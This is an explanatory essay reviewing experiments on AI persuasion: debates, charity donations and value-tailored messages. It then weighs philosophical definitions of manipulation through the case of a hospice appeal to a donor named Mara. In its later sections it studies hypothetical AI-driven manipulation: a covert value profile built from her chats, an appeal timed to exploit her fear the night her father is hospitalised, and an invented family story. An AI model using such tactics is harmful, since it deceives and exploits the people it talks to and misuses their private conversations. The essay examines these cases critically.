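During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

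The AI models did all this under an instruction to provide information, so the results are little evidence of their skill with emotion. Some further evidence comes from the human persuaders, who reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts, and the AI models outperformed them by 6.0 points. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to stories when facts were not working.

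### What happened at human speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI restricted to about human length and speed. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

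The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Their sense of being understood fell by 6.8 points and their enjoyment by 6.4. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply in a short time, not from unusual skill at building rapport.

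However, the test cannot rule out a role for emotion. Shorter messages leave less room for sympathy and examples as well as for facts, and people felt less understood. Even when slowed, the AI was as persuasive as debating champions who had trained specifically to beat it.

An AI loses much of its speed advantage when the appeal is a letter, because a human fundraiser can spend a week on one page and Mara will not see how long it took. The AI could still write thousands of letters cheaply, but these experiments give little reason to think that a single letter from it would move her more than one from a skilled fundraiser.

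### A pound for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each participant chatted with one of the canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted ten minutes. Each participant then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

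Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is better established, with a 95% interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to Claude than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated gave 12.9p more on average.

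Participants also rated their partner on seven possible ways of encouraging people to give:

- **Emotional activation:** arousing feelings about the cause.
- **Implementation intentions:** helping someone form a concrete plan to act.
- **Identity labelling:** describing someone as the kind of person who helps.
- **Commitment escalation:** moving from a small agreement to a larger one.
- **Anticipated regret:** getting someone to imagine regretting that they did nothing.
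- **Issue information:** giving facts about the problem.
- **Impact information:** giving facts about what a donation achieves.

Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. The gaps were largest for implementation intentions (15.0 points), commitment escalation (12.6) and impact information (10.3), and smaller for emotional activation.

The ratings do not establish that Claude raised more money by arousing more emotion. People who have just been convinced may think well of everything their partner did, which would explain why Claude scored higher on every question. The ratings also match Claude's instructions poorly. The researchers had told it to focus on what donations achieve, but its biggest lead was for helping people form a plan.

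Even accurate ratings of emotion would not show whether the emotion caused people to donate. Learning what a pound can buy for a child might both arouse compassion and give someone a practical reason to donate, so the person could feel more and give more even if the feeling did not affect the donation. The decision to give may also produce a warm feeling. To find out what emotion contributes, researchers have to vary it deliberately and see whether donations change.

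### Varying the emotion

The petition experiments came closer to this. In the second, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies. Seven corresponded to the mechanisms just listed, including issue information, and the eighth let the AI combine them all.

Every strategy increased signing: the combined one by 23.7 percentage points, implementation intentions by 21.2, commitment escalation by 20.6 and issue information by 16.2, the lowest figure. Emotional activation must therefore have increased it by between 16.2 and 20.6 points. When participants reported what they had experienced, each single strategy generally scored highest on the mechanism it was meant to activate. By their own account, the AI could arouse emotion when told to, and the emotional conversations got many of them to sign.

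But an emotional approach had no special advantage. Any friendly conversation about the petition would probably have produced some of the increase, since the control group talked about something else. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the petition, so such an appeal may do more to get people to act on existing concern than to create it. Mara might be that sort of reader if she thinks well of hospices but has never got round to giving.

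Studies of charity chatbots have varied emotional tone more directly. In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) had 344 people talk to a chatbot that used either optimistic or pessimistic language to raise money for animal welfare. Participants saw a happy picture, a distressing picture or no picture before the chat, and chose the size of an imaginary donation afterwards.

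People trusted the optimistic chatbot more, felt closer to it and thought it more competent, but they did not donate more. A charity that chose the chatbot people liked more would therefore not have raised more money. Surprisingly, people who saw no picture donated more and reported more empathy than those who saw one.

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) went on to vary the personality that a charity chatbot expressed through its language. According to Wei and colleagues' summary of the two studies, these changes in style affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. People who reported more empathy did tend to give more. Empathy may have led them to give, but people who already care about a cause are also likely to report more empathy and donate more, whatever the chatbot's style.

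These results do not show that emotion is useless for raising money, because Genç and colleagues compared a hopeful tone with a gloomy one and did not test an unemotional version. Earlier research they review suggests that hopeful messages improve people's attitudes while distressing ones arouse guilt and prompt action, so the two tones could have raised donations equally in different ways. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a slight difference between the tones. With about 172 people per tone, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, and a smaller one could still bring in a lot of money for a charity with a million supporters. The donations were also imaginary and cost participants nothing, so they are a weak guide to what people would really give.

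### How well these experiments test emotional appeals

Trying to change political opinions in a single typed chat is in some ways a poor test of emotional appeals. People asked about a policy have good reason to want facts and may reasonably distrust a touching story, but they may respond quite differently when asked to help a dying patient. The persuaders were also strangers, and people may be more affected by someone they know and trust. Canvassers usually work face to face, so a text chat takes away their voice and facial expressions.

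Another limitation is that participants were paid to take part, so the researchers already had their attention. A charity has to get people's attention first, and much of the effect of emotion may come from making someone open the letter and read past the first line. An experiment in which everyone reads the message would not measure that effect.

The objection is weaker against the experiments on donations and petitions, which measured real actions and included causes such as child poverty and animal welfare. A more personal medium also might not change the results much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and sympathetic listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

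There is good evidence that AI can get people to act for a charitable or political cause, at least when the action is easy. The evidence also suggests that AI can arouse emotion when asked to. It is unclear whether the emotion adds anything to a well-informed appeal, because studies that varied the emotion found little difference and were not designed to separate its effect from that of the rest of the message.

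A monthly donation is also a much bigger request than part of a £1 bonus, and the donor has to keep giving. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the attitude questions, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their chat, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. A letter might persuade Mara to sign up but have little influence on whether she is still giving in the summer.

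## Whether knowing someone's values makes an appeal stronger

A fundraiser can write Mara a good letter knowing only her address. Knowing her values helps the charity only if a letter tailored to them would raise more from her than an equally well-written letter sent to everybody. If the letters weren't equally well written, the personal one might raise more simply because its author took more trouble over it.

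### Arguing from the reader's values

Most of the research on human persuaders concerns moral reframing, or arguing from values that the audience already holds. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) describes a "moral empathy gap" between American liberals and conservatives, who start from different moral concerns and so fail to persuade each other. For example, a supporter of same-sex marriage will often argue from fairness. An argument reframed for conservatives describes same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic Americans", a phrase that Kodapanakkal and colleagues quote from Feinberg and Willer's experiments.

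Those experiments, published in 2015, covered same-sex marriage, health care, military spending and the official language of the United States. Reframed arguments were typically more effective than arguments based on the persuader's own values. Willer, a sociologist, told Stanford News (2015) that the most effective arguments connected a political position to the audience's moral values in a new way.

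Reframing an argument may persuade people by making the position seem closer to their values. A conservative who values loyalty to the nation may see same-sex marriage as the other side's cause. If a message persuades her that same-sex couples are as patriotic as she is, the policy conflicts less with her values, and she has less reason to oppose it. Feinberg and Willer's analyses support this account, since readers who saw a reframed argument thought the position fit their values better, and this helped to explain why they were persuaded.

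Reframing may not make an appeal to Mara much stronger. It removes an apparent conflict between a cause and someone's values, but as a nurse with a sick father, she is unlikely to think that hospices conflict with hers.

*Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) reviews other researchers' tests of the technique, several of which succeeded. Environmental messages about pollution and purity brought conservatives' attitudes level with liberals'. Reframed videos weakened American conservatives' opposition to wearing masks, and the effect lasted at least a week. In a field experiment by Kalla and colleagues, people became more supportive of abortion after conversations tailored to the moral values each person had expressed. This experiment is the closest to Mara's case, because in most of the others the researchers assigned values to people according to their politics.

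But Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla also list five papers in which reframing did not work, or worked only in part. In one, it succeeded with conservative values but not with liberal ones. Feinberg and Willer suggest that badly constructed messages may be partly to blame, because a reframed message has to arouse the right moral emotion and sound right to the reader. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since researchers can blame any failure on the wording. They could avoid this by testing the emotional effect of their messages before measuring persuasion.

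Moral arguments may also be no more persuasive than other kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock* describes work by Kodapanakkal and colleagues in which moral and economic arguments about new technologies were about equally persuasive, though the moral ones could make people less willing to compromise.

People seldom reframe their arguments without help. When Feinberg and Willer asked people to write an argument to persuade their political opponents, fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose between two ready-made environmental messages for a conservative audience, and 73% chose the one that appealed to conservative values. Those who chose the other message mostly wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. A language model can write either version in seconds, so a charity that uses one no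 longer needs a writer who is able and willing to argue from values they don't hold.

### Whether persuaders and the persuaded share values

Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*. They studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster whose view has changed awards the commenter a "delta". The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label the nineteen Schwartz values in conversations between one poster and one commenter, then measured how far the two differed on the values both mentioned. For example, if the two mention four of the same values and take opposite sides on one, their misalignment is 1/4.

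Successful commenters tended to have values closer to the poster's before the conversation began, and the two people's values also moved closer as they talked. The commenters did not have to stray far from the values they usually expressed.

This fits moral reframing, but it is unclear whether the alignment in values caused the persuasion or resulted from it. The final measure covers the whole conversation, including what the poster wrote while changing their mind, and a poster who has been persuaded may well start to talk about the commenter's values. Conversations that earned a delta were also longer and mentioned more values, which gave the two people more chances to find common ground.

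### Why the test needs three letters

An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning letters at random, but it also needs to include a generic letter. Many experiments compare a message that matches the reader with one that matches somebody else. Suppose that matched letters raise £5 on average and wrongly matched letters raise £3. If a generic letter would have raised £3, matching is worth £2 and a mistake costs nothing, so the charity should personalise its letters. If a generic letter would have raised £5, matching is worth nothing and a mistake costs £2, so the charity should not personalise them. An experiment without the generic letter would give the same result in both cases.

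To test whether knowing someone's values makes an appeal stronger, researchers need to compare a letter matched to the reader's values, a generic letter and a letter matched to the wrong values. This design is rare in research on AI persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

### Ten cents for cancer research

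Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, used all three kinds of message in two experiments on donations. Each participant saw six short social media posts, presented as coming from six real American cancer charities. A person wrote one post of each kind and GPT-4.5 wrote the other, though participants didn't know this. They could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide any part of it among the charities. They also liked or disliked each post and rated how persuasive it was.

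Participants had already given their age, gender, political views and religiosity, which placed them in one of 24 groups. A matched post addressed the participant's own group, while a wrongly matched post addressed an opposite one. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

Sixteen students and researchers trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts for the first experiment, which had 658 participants. The AI posts received an average of 14.2% of the bonus each and the human posts 12.7%. Matched posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, while wrongly matched posts raised roughly 0.14 cents less per post. When Caffier and colleagues compared how people divided the money they gave, matched posts still did better than wrongly matched ones, but the overall effect of personalisation narrowly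 missed statistical significance.

The second experiment, with 642 people, gave the human writers a better chance. Caffier and colleagues recruited 164 ordinary Americans, asked them to write for people like themselves, and promised $10 to the authors of the ten most successful posts. The AI posts still did better, with 13.3% of the bonus each compared with 10.5%. This time matched posts also raised more than generic ones:

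| Second experiment | Generic | Matched | Wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus per post, human and AI posts together | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of AI posts (1 to 7) | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of human posts (1 to 7) | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |
| Reaction to AI posts (−1 = dislike, 1 = like) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

A match raised donations in only one experiment, and a mismatch lowered them only in the other. In both experiments, people liked mismatched AI posts less and found them less persuasive, but they showed no such reaction to mismatched human posts. Perhaps GPT-4.5 followed its instructions about the audience more closely than the human writers did, which would make its mismatches easier to notice.

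Caffier and colleagues think that personalisation worked better the second time because the human writers knew their audience. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AI posts were the same as in the first experiment and there was no clear sign that matching helped the human posts more than the AI ones. The gain may have come mostly from the human posts, with too few participants to detect the difference, or the results of the two experiments may differ partly by chance.

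The setting also limits what a charity can learn from the result. Participants saw all six posts on one page, and money they gave to one charity could not go to another. The experiments therefore mainly tested whether matching attracts money to one cancer charity rather than another, not whether it makes people more generous. Matching gained about a quarter of a cent per post, and the money came from the researchers. None of the writers were professional fundraisers.

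Most importantly for Mara, the posts were tailored to demographics and religiosity, not to values. Two religious women of the same age who vote the same way can still disagree about whether to leave a sick parent for a better job.

### What earlier systems knew about the reader

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results, and they differed in what the model knew about the reader. In four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024), messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles did better than non-personalised ones. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 demographic information about its debate opponent, and it was more persuasive than a human debater in roughly two thirds of the trials. That comparison cannot show what the information added, because GPT-4 might have been more persuasive than the human without it.

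Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages using people's demographic and political details, and found no clear advantage over its untargeted messages. In the much larger British experiments on political persuasion, personalisation also produced only small gains, and an instruction to use moral reframing was less effective than a plain one.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tailored advertisements to personality instead. They showed 400 people a one-line advertisement for an invented phone, written by GPT-3.5 or a human expert for people high in either openness (interest in new ideas and experiences) or neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress). After seeing the AI's openness advertisement, people high in openness rated their intention to buy the phone at 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.69 for other people. For the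 AI's neuroticism advertisement, people high in neuroticism gave a lower average rating than others (3.77 compared with 4.15), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Meguellati and colleagues did not include a generic advertisement. They also compared different people's responses to the same advertisement, but the claim about personalisation concerns how the same person responds to different ones. Open people may be keener on new phones, which would be easy to test by checking whether they also gave higher ratings to the advertisement meant for neurotic people.

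In a second experiment, 800 people chose between a human's advertisement and an AI's, both of which used a general technique such as expert endorsement or popularity. They preferred the AI's untailored advertisement 59.1% of the time. Because this experiment also used much newer models than the first and added AI-generated pictures, the difference in results may not mean that AI gains more from general persuasive skill than from personalisation.

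A system can also adapt to a reader's temporary state. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues on heart rate and pupil size, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when the chatbot had these signals and in 12 of 46 when it did not. The average difference in attitude was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07).

The signals may not explain the advantage, because the chatbot always received them together with an instruction to adapt to the person's state. With both, it asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions, which could have been more persuasive whatever the person was feeling. A third condition could test this by giving the chatbot the same instruction with somebody else's heartbeat. If that worked just as well, the advantage would come from the change in style rather than from knowledge of the person.

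### Giving a model the whole value profile

Of these studies, only Matz and colleagues' came close to testing values. The failures of demographic targeting would still be evidence against value-based appeals if a model could infer people's values from their demographics. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) provides some evidence that it can't, at least when the model is small.

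Researchers took 152 varied profiles from Americans who had completed the 57-item portrait questionnaire and had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answer requests for advice from each of them. Another model scored how strongly each answer expressed the values relevant to the request. The researchers compared the order of those scores with the person's own priorities.

| What the model received | Average rank correlation with the person's values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
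|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All nineteen value scores, in words | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Only the most relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The most relevant values, plus extra training on each | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details made almost no difference. The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model. A message tailored to someone's age and politics may therefore fit their values little better than a generic one. If it fails to persuade them, that is weak evidence that an appeal fitted to their values would also fail.

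Giving the model fewer values also worked better than giving it all of them. To choose which ones to use, Poole and Jahanbakhsh multiplied two numbers for each value:

selection score = the person's centred score × relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1)

Suppose Mara asks whether to apply for the promotion again, and her centred scores are +1.0 for benevolence, +0.9 for stimulation, +0.6 for security and +0.4 for achievement. Benevolence and achievement are fully relevant to her question, security is partly relevant and stimulation is irrelevant. Her selection scores are then 1.0 for benevolence, 0.4 for achievement, 0.3 for security and 0 for stimulation. The model would receive only benevolence and achievement, even though achievement is generally the least important of the four to her. The prompt also names relevant values that matter less to the person than average, so that the model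 can give them less weight.

However, human readers barely noticed the improvement. In a check with 51 people, readers rated how strongly answers expressed the selected values on a six-point scale, and answers based on those values scored only 0.19 points higher than ordinary ones. Readers did not rate the specially trained model on this measure, so they might have noticed a larger difference with it.

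Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect an answer that fits someone's values to be more persuasive to that person, but they measured how well the answer fit, not whether it persuaded them. They also took the values from a questionnaire. A charity that has to infer someone's values from one remark would have a much less reliable profile.

### How accurate the system has to be

Whether Mara's letter should use her values depends on how often the system gets them right. Let *p* be the probability that it identifies the right value, *g* the gain from a matched letter over a generic one, and *l* the loss from a wrongly matched letter. On average, personalising the letter changes the donation by:

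net gain = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

This is positive when:

*p* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a matched letter raises £2 more than a generic one and a wrongly matched letter raises £3 less. The system then has to be right more than 60% of the time (3 ÷ 5). If it is right 68% of the time, personalising gains the charity an average of 40p per letter:

0.68 × £2 − 0.32 × £3 = +£0.40

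If it is right 55% of the time, the charity loses 25p per letter:

0.55 × £2 − 0.45 × £3 = −£0.25

There are few real figures for *g* and *l*, and the best ones disagree. In the second experiment by Caffier and colleagues, a match gained 2.6 percentage points of the bonus and a mismatch lost only 0.1. If these averages are accurate, a system would need to be right only about 4% of the time to do as well as a generic letter. In their first experiment, a mismatch lost money while a match brought no clear gain. If the true gain were zero, the threshold would be 100%, and even a perfect system would do no better than a generic letter. Caffier and colleagues sensibly advise fundraisers to use generic appeals when they doubt their data.

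The charity needs to know *p*, the probability that it has identified a value that matters to Mara. It would have to estimate *p* by checking the system's choice of value against what a sample of its own supporters say matters to them. The models' 68.3% accuracy on the Russian texts is no guide to *p*, because it measures how often they identified a value that a clear text expresses. Gemini's rate of exact matches with people's questionnaire answers isn't *p* either, because a fundraiser doesn't need to know whether Mara would answer 5 or 6.

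Near misses complicate the calculation as well. Suppose the system is right 55% of the time as before, and half of its mistakes, as on the Russian texts, are confusions between neighbouring values that cost only £1 instead of £3. Personalising then becomes worthwhile:

0.55 × £2 − 0.225 × £1 − 0.225 × £3 = +£0.20

The wrongly matched posts in Caffier and colleagues' experiments appealed to values about as far from the reader's as possible, so an ordinary mistake may weaken an appeal less than their results suggest. But mistaking a value for one close to it on Schwartz's circle may still do serious harm. If a writer mistook Mara's benevolence for conformity, the letter might play on her guilt, and so be less effective than one about something irrelevant to her, such as adventure.

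The charity could personalise only some of its letters. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time for half of the supporters and 40% of the time for the other half. It is right 60% of the time overall, so personalising every letter would gain nothing. Personalising only the letters to the first half would gain £1 per personalised letter, or 50p per supporter overall. To do this, the charity would need to know when the system is likely to be wrong, and Gemini's confidence could be very high even when it misread one of Yun and colleagues' participants.

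The gain *g* also varies from person to person. A generic hospice letter already appeals to care for others, a value that most people rank highly, so it may suit Mara. A personal letter can add more for someone with less common priorities, such as a supporter who cares mainly about achievement and might like to hear that the hospice trains the best palliative nurses in the region. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that models were worst at fitting their answers to people who put power or achievement first, so a model may be least able to write a personal letter for the people with whom it could help most.

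So the generic letter is probably the better choice for Mara. The charity has only one ambiguous remark to go on, and a good letter about a hospice will mention care anyway.

### Values in emotional support

A system can also use someone's values for that person's benefit. Suppose Mara tells the chatbot that she feels trapped, and it reminds her how much being there for her father matters to her. This might comfort her more than general sympathy would. Some psychotherapies, such as acceptance and commitment therapy, similarly encourage people to act on their values even when distressed.

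Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, built a system for this purpose. They used conversations from a Reddit forum where people describe their troubles and strangers reply. When a reply led the troubled person to answer positively, the researchers treated the values in that answer as worth reinforcing at that point in the conversation. They trained one model to predict these values and another to write a reply that would bring them out. A third model talks to the user and can use or ignore that reply.

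Training rewarded this third model when the values it was aiming for appeared in the user's next few messages. The reward for a reply at turn *t* was:

*R* = *N*(*t* + 1) + *N*(*t* + 2) + *N*(*t* + 3)

Here *N* counts how often those values appear in the user's message at each later turn.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on 120 distressed people simulated by GPT-4o-mini. Another model estimated their remaining distress on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 1.75 after conversations with the system and 1.89 when GPT-4o-mini acted as the supporter with the same suggestions. A version of the system trained to reinforce positive emotions instead of values scored 1.86, which was not significantly different from 1.75. The estimates correlated at only 0.345 with ratings that real people gave after real conversations, so it is unclear whether the system would comfort real people.

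Two of the co-authors, both clinical psychologists, read some of the conversations. They thought the system was good at acknowledging people's difficulties and pointing out their strengths, but wanted it to understand each person's situation more deeply. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to support the user's own values, because the system chooses values that people in similar conversations tended to express. The system would be rewarded if Mara said how much her family means to her, even if she had come to talk about how badly she wanted the job.

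## When an appeal to someone's values is manipulation

If a chatbot steered Mara towards talking about her family, some people would call this manipulation and others would call it tact. Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation that would settle the disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most of them prefer to describe the kind of influence first and then ask whether it is wrong. Otherwise, a critic would have to decide that an appeal was wrong before calling it manipulative, so calling it manipulative would not explain why it was wrong.

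Small changes to the hospice's appeal show where the definitions differ. Suppose that in every version the hospice asks Mara for the same monthly donation and describes a daughter who could just sit with her dying father because its nurses had taken over his care.

- **Open appeal:** The story is true. Mara wrote on the charity's own form that caring for her family matters most to her, and the charity explains that it chose the story for this reason.
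- **Profiled appeal:** The story is the same, but the system chose it using a value profile built from Mara's chats. Nobody has told her that the profile exists.
- **Timed appeal:** The story is true, but the system has learned from her chats that an ambulance took her father to hospital this evening. It sends the appeal within the hour and doesn't mention this.
- **False appeal:** The daughter and her father never existed, and the charity knows it.

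Philosophers have proposed several conditions for telling manipulation apart from other influence, including these:

- **Bypassing reason:** The influence changes what someone does without engaging their capacity to deliberate.
- **Leading astray:** The influencer tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that, by the influencer's own standards, are not ideal for that person. This condition comes from Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996).
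- **Hidden influence:** The influencer covertly affects someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation this way.
- **Indifference:** The influencer wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows them any reasons they have for it. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, proposed this condition.

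Applying them to the four appeals gives these results:

| Condition | Open | Profiled | Timed | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No |
| Leading astray (Noggle) | No | No | Yes, if the charity expects her fear to distort her judgement | Yes |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Only if her love for her father counts as a weakness | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Depends on why the charity chose it | Depends on why the charity chose it | Yes, if the charity wanted only the effect of her fear | Usually |

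### Reasoning well from a false story

Even the false appeal does not bypass reason. Mara reads the story, thinks about it and draws a sensible conclusion from a false premise. Taken strictly, the condition that manipulation must bypass reason fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising (as people popularly imagine them), but hardly any of the guilt trips, flattery and exaggeration that people ordinarily call manipulation.

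If we loosen the condition so that any influence other than rational argument counts as manipulation, it might include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for an interview, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. One could also follow Dow and count a well-founded emotion as part of good reasoning. This seems right, but it leaves open which emotional appeals are well founded, which is close to the original question.

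Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator can move away from their ideal settings. A belief falls short of its ideal if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention also falls short when a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice.

These ideals are the manipulator's own. This makes manipulation resemble lying, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* counts as one attraction of Noggle's approach. Someone who repeats a falsehood they believe has not lied. Similarly, if the AI system had invented the family and the charity had believed the family was real, the charity would have misled Mara without manipulating her.

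But some manipulators sincerely hold terrible standards. Klenk discusses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father, Mike, wants his daughter Janice to cancel a trip to New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she gives in out of guilt. Mike thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty, so her guilt is appropriate by his standards. He therefore does not meet Noggle's condition, although this looks like a plain case of manipulation. Some philosophers instead judge the person's beliefs and emotions by an objective standard. That would count Mike as a manipulator, but it would also count the charity that honestly believed its system's story.

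Klenk's condition works less well for a different kind of false story. Suppose the charity invented a typical family to show Mara accurately what her money would pay for. It cared about showing her real reasons, so it was not indifferent, but it knew she would falsely believe the family was real. Noggle's condition gives the better result, because the charity could have illustrated the same reasons while telling her the family was fictional.

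### A profile that Mara never sees

The open and profiled appeals contain the same story, and Mara's compassion is an equally fitting response to both. So neither leads her astray in Noggle's sense, unless the charity encourages a false belief about the letter itself, for instance by opening with "We are writing to all our neighbours".

The profiled appeal is hidden, since Mara can't easily find out why she received this story. But the definition by Susser and colleagues also includes exploiting weaknesses in decision-making, and loving one's father is not such a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a shorter definition by the same three authors, that manipulation is hidden influence, and the profiled appeal meets it.

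A fundraiser might reply that every letter involves choices the reader doesn't see. The charity has to tell some story, just as a surgeon describing an operation has to mention either its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate first. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a crowded train. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

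The example shows that people can misuse an influence they cannot avoid having, but not that it is wrong to choose deliberately how to use it. The shove is wrong because of what it does to the rival, and a passenger who deliberately moved aside to let him off would do nothing wrong. The charity may therefore choose its story on purpose, and a critic has to ask what effect the charity chose it for.

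Alan Strudler's version of the hidden-influence idea, which the encyclopedia also quotes, is more useful here. He thinks an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. If Mara learned about the profile and still found the story a good reason to give, her ignorance did not move her. She might still throw the letter away because the charity should not have used her chats. That would be a serious complaint about privacy, but not about how the story affected her thinking.

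Researchers can test whether an influence still works once people know about it, much as Wei and colleagues did by telling participants halfway through that the chatbot was using their bodily signals.

Klenk objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it would end as soon as Mara discovered the profile, even though the charity had done nothing differently. He worries that governments would then educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. The objection is not decisive, because deception also requires somebody to believe the falsehood, and people can still condemn a failed attempt to deceive. Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues count only successful hiding as manipulation, but they could condemn failed attempts too without giving up much.

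### The evening at the hospital

Open influence is a harder problem for them. The timed appeal fits their definition well, because the charity exploits Mara's fear without her knowledge. But suppose the charity begins its letter, "We know that your father went into hospital tonight." The charity is no longer hiding anything about the timing, yet the letter seems, if anything, worse.

Klenk gives several examples of manipulation in plain sight. In one, which he takes from Moti Gorin, a man openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion to him. In another, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but still begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

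Some philosophers regard open pressure as a form of manipulation, even when the person could refuse. For example, a patient may take a drug she doubts because her doctor has made clear that he will be upset if she refuses. A defender of the hidden-influence condition can reply that if a person sees the influence and can't resist it, it is coercion, and if she can resist it but gives in, she has simply acted for a bad reason. This reply ignores the many cases, like the patient's, in which refusing is possible but hard.

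In a 2025 theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle treats trickery and pressure as ways of inducing mistakes. Trickery induces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Under pressure, Mara might commit to a monthly payment tonight even though she knows she shouldn't. It is still uncertain whether all manipulative pressure works like this, because someone may sensibly give in to a nagging teenager to get some peace.

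If the story gives Mara a good reason to donate, it will give her the same reason next month, when she can look at her bank balance calmly. The charity can fairly say in defence of its timing that her fear for her father is entirely appropriate, and that tonight she may understand better than ever why hospices matter. But the main thing it gains by writing tonight is that her fear makes her more likely to give.

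### Indifference and the open appeal

By Klenk's condition, even the open appeal might be manipulation. Suppose the charity tested twenty stories, kept the one that raised the most money, and would just as happily have sent a picture of a kitten. Then it did not care whether the story showed Mara a reason to give, even though the story did show her one. (In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk explains why he stopped calling this attitude "carelessness". The word suggested lazy people, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.)

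Many things count as manipulation on this view, including parents getting small children to behave by whatever means work. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is wrong in itself. Calling the open appeal manipulative would therefore not settle whether the charity had done anything wrong.

Under Klenk's condition, if two charities sent Mara the same letter, one because the story explains what hospices do and the other because it brings in donations, only the second would be acting manipulatively. Klenk can accept this because his condition describes what a manipulator does, not what it is to be manipulated, though Mara probably cares more about what has happened to her.

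All four conditions face serious objections, and some philosophers doubt that any single definition can cover everything people call manipulation. Barnhill suggests finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. This is a sensible approach for Mara, who can object to an invented family, a secret profile or an appeal sent on the worst night of her year without first deciding which of them counts as manipulation.

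### Whether a tailored appeal respects Mara

Even if the story is true, the timing is ordinary and Mara knows why she received it, it is still unclear whether fitting the appeal to her values is a way of respecting her or using her.

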